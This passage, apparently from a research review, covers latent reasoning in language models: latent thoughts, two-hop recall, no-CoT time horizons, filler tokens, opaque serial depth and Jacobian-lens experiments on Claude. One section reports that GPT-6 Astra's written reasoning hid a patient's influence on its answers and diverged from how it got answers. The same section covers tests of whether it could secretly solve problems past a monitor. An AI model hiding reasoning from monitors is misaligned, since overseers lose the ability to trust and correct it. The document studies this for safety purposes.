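The replacements are convincing for legal moves in this model, but they may be weak evidence about difficult reasoning. The model still wrote the other three sections of its explanation after the latent thoughts, so it could do any necessary reasoning there. It also matched the chess engine's best move only 9% to 10% of the time, about as often as a random legal move would, so there may have been little successful reasoning for the vectors to encode. The study has a single author and used one base model, with one training run for each version.

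Results on mathematics are less uniform. Kshirsagar describes Switch, a similar method applied to an 8-billion-weight Qwen model. Its developers tested only problems that the model had solved using latent thoughts, so accuracy started at 100%. Replacing those thoughts with random vectors of the same length lowered accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, skipping the latent step lowered it by 19, and using zeros lowered it by about 67. The 9.5-point loss suggests that content matters somewhat more in this model than in the chess model, although any disturbance could only lower a score that started at 100%.

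Li and colleagues' results on logic puzzles are another reason for doubt. In their smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, feeding back hidden vectors gave 45.9% accuracy, while feeding in a constant vector instead gave 71.4%. If the hidden vectors were a useful scratchpad in that model, they should have done better than a vector that contains no information about the question.

Other studies that Kshirsagar cites also disagree. Zhang and co-workers found that Coconut's vectors act as placeholders and that the model relies on shortcuts. Chang and co-workers found that larger models hold compressed information about the reasoning steps and that the earliest vectors influence the answer most. A study using activation patching reported that CODI's vectors alternate between storing results and computing with them. Aswal and co-workers then repeated the tests on control models that lacked either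 CODI's feedback of hidden vectors or its training curriculum, and found the same alternation.

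## Combining two stored facts without writing the first answer

When a model multiplies 17 × 6, it can compute the unwritten steps from the digits in the question. Other questions have an unwritten step that the model must recall. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it has to get from the song to John Lennon, and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. In such questions, the weights hold two facts, A → B and B → C, and the model has to get from A to C without writing B.

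Such questions test whether a model can combine the facts it knows or only recite them. A model could store every combination as a separate fact, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If 2,000 people, places and things each have 20 facts linking them to others in the group, there are 40,000 facts and 800,000 ways to chain two of them.

### Finding B too late

Within a forward pass, the model has to find B before it reaches the layers where it looks up B → C. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this order in six open models with about 7 to 70 billion weights. They built 82,020 questions from the public database Wikidata and removed those a model could answer with part of the question missing. A model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with Yoko Ono, for example, may only be associating her with the song.

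The researchers read the activations with Patchscopes, which uses the model to describe what an activation encodes. They copy the activation into a new prompt that lists names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and let the model describe the last item. If it describes John Lennon, the activation encoded him.

When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, B first became readable at about layer 9 of 32, at the end of the phrase that describes it. C became readable at about layer 13 or 14, at the end of the question. When the model had stored both facts but answered the combined question incorrectly, B first became readable at about layer 12. Suppose the model stores "Lennon's spouse is Ono" only in layers 8 to 11. If it identifies Lennon at layer 12, the layers that hold the fact have already run. The model can then answer only if training has also stored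 the fact in a later layer.

The delay was not consistent across models. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia-6.9B, B appeared slightly earlier in wrong answers than in right ones. Biran and colleagues got better evidence from an intervention. They copied an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the model could process it again. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one copy produced the right answer. The 66% is an upper limit, because a 32-layer model offers 496 pairs of layers and a question counted if any pair worked. Anyone who had to choose the layers without knowing the answer would probably do worse.

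### Invented facts

With real facts, a model may have read the combination somewhere in its training text. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled this out by inventing people, with facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They created 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 pairs, the training data included both facts and the combined question, answered with and without written reasoning. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, and the model was tested on the combined question. With each item worded 30 ways, the training data contained 68,580 questions and answers.

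After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o could all recall the separate facts. They did well on questions that combined two facts when they wrote out their reasoning, but no better than chance when they didn't. In the two open models, the loss on the right answers was about the same as on answers shuffled between questions, so the models gave the right city about as much probability as a wrong one.

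Late arrival alone cannot explain this. If facts ended up in random layers, about half the chains would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, but the loss on the combined questions stayed close to chance. An extra loss that pushed the activation at layer 10 to encode B did not help either. The layer experiment is an imperfect test, because training in stages also made the model worse at the separate facts.

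The same study found that models could combine two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document or the same prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one from pretraining. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often correctly answer who created Kevin's favourite language. So even when a model has learned both facts, its ability to combine them depends on how it learned them.

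### Why practice matters for the second fact

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied this in an eight-layer transformer that they trained from scratch on meaningless symbols. Their data followed the design of *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), an earlier study of very long training. The network saw 40,000 single facts about 2,000 entities, along with 273,600 examples that combined two facts. These examples used only 38,000 of the facts, called practised here, and left the other 2,000 unpractised.

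The network soon learned the combined examples in its training data. The table shows how it did on new combinations, next to a modified "looped" network:

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | Partial success, later still | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance | 97% |
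| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance | 84% |

Balesni and colleagues' test chains belong in the last row, since neither of their facts had appeared in a combined example. Kevin and Python may belong in the second row, if the model had already practiced using facts about Python during pretraining.

The delayed success in the first row is a case of grokking, which Zhang and colleagues linked to a change in how the network represents B. In a combined question, they replaced the activation for B at layer 5 with the activation for the same B from a different single fact. This is like replacing Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" with Lennon as the father of Sean Lennon. Early in training, the replacement usually ruined the answer. Later it no longer did, so the network had come to represent B in much the same way whichever fact led to it. The change happened first for practised facts, as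 accuracy in the first row rose, and later for unpractised ones, as accuracy in the second row rose.

The network must represent B consistently, and its upper layers must be able to use that representation. When the network answers a single question such as "Lennon, spouse", the lower layers already retrieve Ono, and the upper layers only have to convert her representation into an output. A linear map from layer 5 predicted the final activations almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for combined questions. The upper layers therefore learn to look up Ono from an internal representation of Lennon only if the training data contain combined examples that require it.

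Zhang and colleagues tested this by continuing to train only the upper layers on the unpractised single facts, which they supplied as internal activations instead of input symbols. The training included no new combinations, but accuracy in the two failing rows rose substantially. This is good evidence that the network has to learn the second fact again in its upper layers, at least in a model this small.

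The looped network avoids the second round of learning. Its top four layers have the same weights as its bottom four, so it can look up the same facts in both halves. This works only if the network represents B similarly in both places. The cosine similarity between B at layer 5 and B as an input at layer 1 was 0.81 in the looped network and about zero in the ordinary one. On questions in ordinary language, a looped network of the same type scored 79% in the third row and 66% in the fourth.

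*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), which also studied transformers that share weights between layers, reports that a network follows the same reasoning path on familiar kinds of question before and after grokking. On this account, long training fits memorised facts into a structure that already exists. The paper also finds that grokking and the formation of a general circuit can each occur without the other.

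### The identity bridge

Balesni and colleagues' attempt to put the facts in the right layers may have failed because the model's representation of B had the wrong form for looking up C. Training on single facts doesn't require a model to represent B similarly when giving it as an answer and when reading it in a question. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) tested this in a small GPT-2 model in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*. They took the activation from which the model answers B and inserted it where the model normally reads B in a question about C. The model completely failed to produce C.

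As a remedy, Lin and colleagues added examples in which the model reads B and outputs B, which they call an identity bridge. Small models of three modern designs, trained on these examples and the single facts but no combined ones, answered nearly all the combined questions in the simplest setting. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of possible first relations rose from one to nine. When the researchers kept the identity examples for only some of the entities, accuracy closely followed the proportion they kept.

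The success may not involve two steps, however. Lin and colleagues analysed a one-layer model in which every input token simply adds its own scores to the possible outputs:

f(X) = (E_1 + E_2 + … + E_s) · W

Here E_i is the vector for the i-th token and W turns the sum into scores. Suppose the scores in our example are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Token | Lennon | Ono | Any other spouse |
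|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| performer | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| spouse | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Ono wins because "Imagine" gives her one point, even though no training example links the song to her. With the identity bridge, the token "Lennon" must give high scores to both Lennon and Ono. Gradient descent favours solutions with few independent patterns, and the one with the fewest raises Ono's score for every token that points to Lennon. Under some technical assumptions, Lin and colleagues proved that in the simplest setting the right answer wins with the identity bridge and loses without it. The model gets from A to C through an association formed during training, without looking up B.

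Larger models may do something similar. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts, then tested them on prompts that left out the first relation, for example asking where a novel was born without mentioning its author. When the models had newly learned to answer a question, the right answer had become more likely even with these prompts. The small GPT-2 model also showed signs of a more genuine two-step method when it had smaller starting weights or stronger weight decay. Its activations after the first fact moved closer to those for B, and its accuracy in the harder settings recovered considerably.

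### Answers that become readable before B

If a model works through the facts in order, B should become readable before C. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions with two to four steps, using Patchscopes on GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. On two-step questions that Llama answered correctly, B appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1, as predicted. On four-step questions, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first intermediate result at layer 5.6.

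Averages hide some cases in which the final answer becomes readable before the first intermediate result. Among questions where both were readable in Llama, this happened in 37% of two-step questions, 46% of three-step questions and 70% of four-step questions. Computation at the end of the question in layer 4, for example, cannot use a result that the model first finds at an earlier word in layer 5. So unless the method missed an earlier trace of the intermediate result, the answer must have become available in some other way.

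Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related names at once, prompted by the whole question, and that attention in later layers picks out the answer. The probability of C is then a sum over different routes:

P(C) = P(stepwise) · P(C | stepwise) + P(direct) · P(C | direct) + other routes

If the stepwise route has a weight of 0.7 and leads to C 90% of the time, and the direct route has a weight of 0.3 and leads to C 50% of the time, the total probability of C is 0.63 + 0.15 = 0.78. Back-patching fits this explanation too, because it could work by strengthening early recall instead of letting the model use a B that it recalled too late.

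Part of the reversal could be noise. Patchscopes sometimes produces common names, such as countries, from early layers that do not encode them, and a common name may happen to be the answer. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 10% of outputs most similar to the questions, Llama's average gap on four-step questions shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. Filtering each question separately left a gap of 0.8 layers. On average, the final answer in GPT-J appeared after the first intermediate result, even on four-step questions.

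Their interventions also suggest that the mix of routes depends on the model. They added noise to the question's subject in one run, copied single activations from it into a normal run, and measured how much less likely the right answer became. In GPT-J, early activations near the end of the question mattered more than activations at the subject, especially for longer chains. In Llama, the stronger model, activations at the subject mattered much more. The direct route therefore seems to supplement step-by-step recall, and weaker models may rely on it more. This route is also less surprising in real text, where songs, performers and spouses often occur together, than in Zhang and colleagues' random symbols.

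### Two steps within a prompt

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) put all the needed facts in the prompt, so the models didn't have to recall anything from their weights. The study trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on 1 to 2 trillion tokens each. Each prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked when one of the second three was born. If Ben was born in 1962 and Dora was born in the same year as Ben, the model has to go from Dora to Ben to 1962. Guessing among the three years gives 33% accuracy.

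Transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on 1 trillion tokens, did best, scoring about 50%. If a model solves a share k of the questions and guesses the rest with a one-in-three chance of being right, k + (1 − k)/3 = 0.5 gives k = 0.25, so these models may have solved about a quarter. Every other model scored within five points of guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of the advantage. But every type of model scored at least 99% when a short prompt stated the requested year directly, so the difficulty came from the link between the two people.

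This seems to conflict with Balesni and colleagues' finding that models can combine two facts from the same prompt, but their models had much more training. Allen-Zhu tested models straight after pretraining, whereas Balesni and colleagues' models included Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had also been trained to follow instructions. Allen-Zhu notes that Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative, was pretrained on about 15 times as many tokens as Allen-Zhu's models. The result shows that models learn this skill slowly from ordinary web text, not that 8 billion weights are too few for it. Allen-Zhu recommends adding two-step examples early in pretraining, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the upper layers need such training.

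Larger models do answer some two-step questions about real facts. Balesni and colleagues tested frontier models of the time on Biran and colleagues' questions. The models were less accurate without written reasoning, but the gap seemed to shrink as models grew. A larger model is also more likely to have memorised the combination. Citing *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), Balesni and colleagues say that memorised answers explain much of this success, but not all of it.

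The question about Kevin's favourite language is better evidence, because no pretraining text could have contained the answer. Balesni and colleagues regard such successes as proof of two-step reasoning inside the model. But Lin and colleagues' work suggests that learning that Kevin likes Python may also have strengthened a direct association between Kevin and Python's creator. In that case, the model would still have combined two facts, but during training rather than while answering. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers can swap B for another entity during the forward pass and check whether the answer changes to match, as they have done in Claude models with the Jacobian lens.

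## Measuring how much models can work out with nothing written

Questions that combine two facts test one kind of unwritten step. For a broader measure, researchers have the model answer immediately, without reasoning in text. They then gauge the questions it can still answer by how long a person would need for them. This method requires only the model's outputs, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret.

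### Fitting a time horizon

The measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time, where length means the time a human expert takes. To estimate it, researchers record which tasks the model gets right and fit a curve such as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

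where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half. A model with h = 3 minutes and s = 1 would solve 80% of 45-second questions and 20% of 12-minute ones.

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research, applied this to models solving mathematics problems without written reasoning. He estimated a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, using a language model's estimates of how long the problems take humans. In June 2026, Ward, Gould and Woodruff extended the work in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* to 43 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other areas. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), with prompts and output formats that left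 no room for reasoning before the answer.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. The horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019 (95% interval: 167 to 691 days). Earlier work found a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks where models may reason in writing. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most progress since then has come from written reasoning.

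The human times are a weak point. Some came from existing data, some from small trials, and the rest from estimates by Claude Opus 4.7. METR (2026) warns that noise in such times tends to inflate the 50% horizon of models that can do nearly all the tasks. For its own software tasks, one correction would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

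Ward and colleagues found roughly the same trend when they used only questions with measured human times. They also tried measuring each question by the fewest tokens OpenAI's o3-mini wrote in a successful attempt, which requires no human times. On that scale, GPT-5.5 reached about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon doubled every 437 days.

A bigger worry is that the test measures memory. A person might need three minutes to work out something that the model simply recalls. Ward and colleagues accept that some of their questions test factual recall, but say that many others depend heavily on reasoning, so the horizon tracks reasoning well but imperfectly. Doubling times for separate subject areas ranged from 246 to 387 days, so the growth does not come from one area. This is a reasonable defence of the trend, but a three-minute horizon still doesn't measure how much computation the model does.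 Even on a reasoning problem, the model may have memorised some parts, such as common products, and computed only the rest.

### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of the test

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Four days later, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ran it on 37 of the same benchmarks. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
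|---|---|---|
| Lookup through a chain of links | 63 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 28 | 92 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64 | 89 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

Astra's prompt was different and encouraged immediate answers, so the comparison is not exact, but different wording is unlikely to explain gains of 40 to 60 points.

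Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, which makes its horizon hard to estimate. Because it failed so few long questions, the fitted curve is nearly flat, with s about 0.28 and h 2.5 hours. In the formula above, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^s. Doubling the odds at every length would therefore multiply h by 2^(1/s), or about 12 in this case, so minor changes to the questions could move the horizon by hours.

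*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* deals with this by adding ten imaginary benchmarks, with human times of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail every question in them. The horizon then falls to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. It is plausible that Astra would fail them all, but the number of imaginary benchmarks is arbitrary and strongly affects the estimate. The median is 1.1 hours with a single two-hour benchmark and 16 minutes with twenty benchmarks. The post gives a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes.

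OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar figure from an independent measurement by the UK AI Security Institute, which put Astra's horizon at 30.9 minutes on mathematics without written reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Ward and colleagues' trend had pointed to about 7 minutes by 2028. But the increase is very uneven across skills. When the post fitted each benchmark separately, the median estimate was 24 minutes for competition mathematics and 15 seconds for KenKen, so a single horizon for "reasoning without writing" hides most of what the model can and cannot do.

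### Meaningless text that improves answers

Some models answer better when meaningless text comes between the question and the answer. This could happen because a model also computes activations at each of these filler tokens and can use them, through attention, when it produces the answer. The model could then work on different parts of a problem at different positions, even though the text contains no reasoning.

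In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models with filler that was identical for every question. The three tasks were four-digit multiplication, arithmetic with five to seven nested operations, and counting the variables in a short piece of code. In the main comparison, the prompt contained ten solved examples and the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100. With the filler, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication. Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.7 percentage points on arithmetic but only 1.0 on multiplication, where it already scored 96%. GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B showed no significant gain on either task.

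Baherwani and colleagues report a largest improvement of 13 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic, but the researchers could not place the filler in its answer themselves through its interface, so that figure may partly reflect which responses they could count.

The content of the filler also matters. Baherwani and colleagues compared 17 kinds, including random numbers, digits of π, Fibonacci numbers and lists of animals. When Qwen3-235B did multiplication, the kinds of filler that lowered accuracy most without solved examples in the prompt raised it most with five or ten. Animal names and other word lists reduced the accuracy of the larger Qwen3.5-397B almost to zero, because the model stopped using the short answer format and produced long outputs. Filler can therefore change how a model behaves as well as how much it computes.

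To look for a mechanism, the researchers studied Qwen3-235B on variable counting, where animal names as filler helped a lot and Fibonacci numbers only a little. They copied the residual stream from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers. Copying at layers 0 to 30 of the model's 94 recovered more than 90% of the difference in performance, while copying at layer 70 or later made the answers worse. Copying at only one token position was not enough to recover the difference. The effect therefore starts early in the network and is spread over the whole filler sequence.

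Probing gave similar results. Baherwani and colleagues averaged the activations over all the filler positions and trained a linear probe to predict the correct answer from them. From layer 15 onwards, the probe did better with animal names as filler than with Fibonacci numbers or no filler. As with any probe, this doesn't show that the model used the information.

Another result suggests that filler doesn't always help by providing extra working space. On multiplication without solved examples, filler still helped when the researchers stopped the filler positions from attending to anything before them. Activations at those positions could not depend on the question, so they could not hold partial products or any other step towards its answer. In that setting, filler must help in some other way, perhaps by shifting the positions of later tokens or changing where the model attends. The patching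 and probing results come from a different task, so extra computation could still explain the gain there.

In the September post, filler also raised Astra's score on competition mathematics. The numbers from 1 to 500 raised it by 12.4 points, and the numbers from 1 to 1,000 raised it by 11.6. But ten tokens of filler lowered Astra's score on a numerical test of strategic reasoning by 14.2 points.

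### How many steps fit between readable tokens

Filler tokens give a transformer more positions to compute at, but hardly any more sequential steps. Attention at each layer can use only what the layers below have computed, so a result that passes through a filler token still has to move up through the same fixed number of layers. To take a longer series of steps, an ordinary transformer has to write a token and read it back.

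Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable intermediate text. They calculate it by breaking the network into basic operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and counting the operations along the longest chain. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. For example, adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because two pairs can be added at the same time and their sums added afterwards.

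Take a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output. Each hidden neuron ends with a ReLU.

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, for a depth of 2.
- The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the ReLU, for a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, for a depth of 1 + 2 = 3.

The total is 9. This is an upper bound, because a more efficient arrangement might compute the same function in fewer steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a bound of 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B at its maximum text length.

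Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar measure with more powerful basic operations, which gives lower counts. For an ordinary transformer with L layers, residual stream width D and a text of T tokens, an earlier version from Redwood Research gives the approximation

depth ≈ L · (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and a text of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷) has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the width adds only 240, and doubling the length of the text adds 60. Writing a thousand tokens of reasoning leaves the depth unchanged, because each token counts as readable and ends the chain.

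If the same model fed its last hidden vector back in for a thousand steps, as Coconut does for a few, it would reach a depth of about 1,000 × 5,160, or 5.2 million, with no readable text between steps. Redwood Research puts the highest depth of any open model that reasons in ordinary text at under 17,000, so a switch to hidden vectors would increase depth far more than the growth of ordinary transformers.

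These numbers describe the longest computation an architecture allows, and a trained model may use much less. Calculating them also requires deciding which outputs count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues accept tokens whose meanings the model first learned from human text or other human-readable data, and still count them as readable after ordinary reinforcement learning, even if the written reasoning becomes illegible. This rule lets developers calculate the depth before training a model, but a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow what the model writes.

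Astra has already prompted a dispute of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing a token. Several safety experts told Fortune that they mainly feared the precedent, since other companies might take the technique much further. Looping 60 layers twice gives roughly the depth of an ordinary 120-layer model, so the number of loops matters more than the use of looping itself. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

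Doubling the depth may still matter. Redwood Research estimates that it would equal years of growth in ordinary models, and considers greater depth a plausible contributor to Astra's less readable reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes do not explain why Astra has more control over its written reasoning. That statement does not directly cover the jump in what Astra can do without writing, although OpenAI found that both abilities increased together.

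### OpenAI's tests of Astra's written reasoning

OpenAI measures readability by giving a second model only the written reasoning and asking it what the first model did, for example whether a hint changed its answer. OpenAI then checks the reply against the known truth. Astra's reasoning was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's for most lengths of reasoning.

Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. On several tests, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning that were equal in length. It remained on a set of health questions in which a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, while the written reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of that opinion.

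Astra is also much better at following instructions about how its reasoning should look, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. In reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. In one test, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the correct answer. That question mostly needs recall, so the example provides little evidence about hidden calculation, but it shows that the text in the reasoning channel can be unrelated to how the model got its answer.

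For a harder test, OpenAI chose mathematics problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and asked it to solve them secretly while doing a programming task. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions always detected the mathematics. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably cannot hide a long chain of reasoning inside unrelated text. What Astra can do unseen therefore seems to be limited to roughly what it can do without writing, so the rise in that ability matters for monitoring.

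### What a correct answer leaves open

A horizon measures what a model can do when researchers don't let it write out its reasoning, and Ward and colleagues do not claim that models hide reasoning in normal use. They consider their figures lower bounds, because reasoning models have had little practice at answering immediately and better prompts might raise the scores. A low score could therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the prompt didn't bring it out.

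High scores are ambiguous too, even when memory is an unlikely explanation. Astra made no mistakes on lookup chains of up to ten links, but it may not have taken ten unwritten steps in a row. If all the links are in the prompt, a transformer could first combine neighbouring links in parallel, turning A → B and B → C into A → C. Each further round doubles the distance covered, so four rounds are enough for a chain of up to sixteen links. A model that works this way would compute different intermediate results from one that follows the links in order, but both would give the same answer.

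## The Jacobian lens experiments on Claude models

Someone would have to examine Astra's internal states while it works to tell whether it follows a lookup chain link by link or combines the links in parallel. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published such a study of the company's Claude models, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They built a lens that lists, for each layer, the words a model is disposed to output, even if it never outputs them. They then altered the representations of those words and checked whether the model's answer changed to match.

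The title refers to global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues claim that language models keep a small set of representations that many later parts of the network can use. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and layer numbers are percentages of the model's depth.

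### Averaging the effect of a small change

Suppose we change the residual stream slightly at one layer and one token. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at that token and, through attention, at later tokens. If the change is small enough, the shift is proportional to it, and a matrix of slopes called the Jacobian describes the relationship. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over many contexts:

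J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t, and h_final,t′ is the stream after the last layer at position t′, which is either t or a later position. The fraction gives the change in each number of the second vector per unit of change in each number of the first. E is the average over both positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. (For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers stopped one layer before the end, because the last layer sometimes added noise.)

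This gives one matrix per layer. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies an activation by this matrix and then applies the model's own last steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Without J_ℓ, this is the logit lens.

Averaging across contexts separates what a representation stands for from what one prompt does with it. Suppose a small push along some direction changes the score of "spider" by 2, 3 and 1 in three contexts, and the score of "eight" by 6, −2 and −1, because only the first context includes a question about legs. "Eight" gains more in the first context, but "spider" gains more on average (2 versus 1), so the lens decodes the direction as "spider".

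Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, the corresponding row of W_U J_ℓ. The J-space is the set of all weighted sums of a few of these vectors, typically no more than 25, with non-negative weights. The limit on the number of vectors is essential because there are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so without it almost any activation could qualify. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

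### From spider to ant

One test prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the J-lens at intermediate layers.

To test whether the answer depended on it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations. If V contains the two J-lens vectors, the edit is

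c = V⁺h,  h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where c holds the amount of each vector in the activation h, V⁺ is the matrix that works out those amounts, and σ swaps them. If the activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the edited one contains 1 and 5. Everything perpendicular to the two vectors stays the same. After the swap, the model answered 6, the number of legs on an ant.

The "spider" vector might have partly encoded the answer, 8, in which case the edit would have swapped the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each edit worked. Swapping the animal took effect about 17% earlier, as we would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

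Swaps also changed what the model planned to write. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" before the second line began. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the planned rhyme had influenced the words leading up to it. Another prompt was a request in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The lens showed the English word "big", and swapping "big" for "long" changed the answer to the Chinese character for "long".

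### 21, then 42, then 49

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". To reach the answer, 49, the model has to work out two unwritten intermediate results, 21 and then 42. The lens showed none of these three numbers in the first third of the layers. All three then rose in its ranking, and their ranks separated around layer 71. 21 reached the top first, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the same depths mattered for the calculation.

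Liu and colleagues often did not find this order in questions with several facts, where the final answer could become readable before the first intermediate result. Arithmetic probably offers fewer shortcuts. A text that mentions "Imagine" is likely to mention Yoko Ono, but a text with the numbers 4, 17, 2 and 7 rarely contains 49. However, the lens shows only the results. It doesn't show whether the model recalled that 4 + 17 = 21 or calculated it with a method like the wave-based one in the modular-addition network.

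Claude models can also do a short calculation while they write something unrelated. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about an old painting while working out 3² − 2. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", "nine", "seven" and finally the rest of the word at successively later layers. The correct result reached the lens's top five words in 95% of trials when the model had only the calculation to do, and in 72% when the instructions also asked it to think about an unrelated concept.

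### How often the swaps work

On 50 questions that combined two facts, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the intermediate result with a random alternative of the same type. The answer changed to match in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, but in only 54% on Haiku 4.5. These successes are hard to explain if the model only uses a direct association between the question and the answer, like the one Lin and colleagues found in small models. Replacing the intermediate result with "ant" should not make such a model answer with the number of legs on an ant. In the failed trials, the model might have used a direct association, or the J-lens vector might have been a poor match for the model's representation.

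A second test asked whether the J-space is special or whether any direction that encodes the intermediate result would do. The researchers built a probe for each result without using the lens. They averaged the activations over various prompts that implied, for example, China, and subtracted the average for all the intermediate results. Then they split the probe into its J-space part, which usually held about 10% to 15% of its variance, and the rest. The table shows how often each swap produced the matching answer on 90 questions:

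| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| Rest of the probe | 28% |
| Rest of the probe, with J-space amounts held fixed | 6% |

The experiment in the last row held the concept's J-space amounts at their values from an unedited run. Most of the remaining effect disappeared, so that effect had come mainly from later layers writing the new concept into the J-space. This is good evidence that the model relies mostly on the small J-space part to answer these questions.

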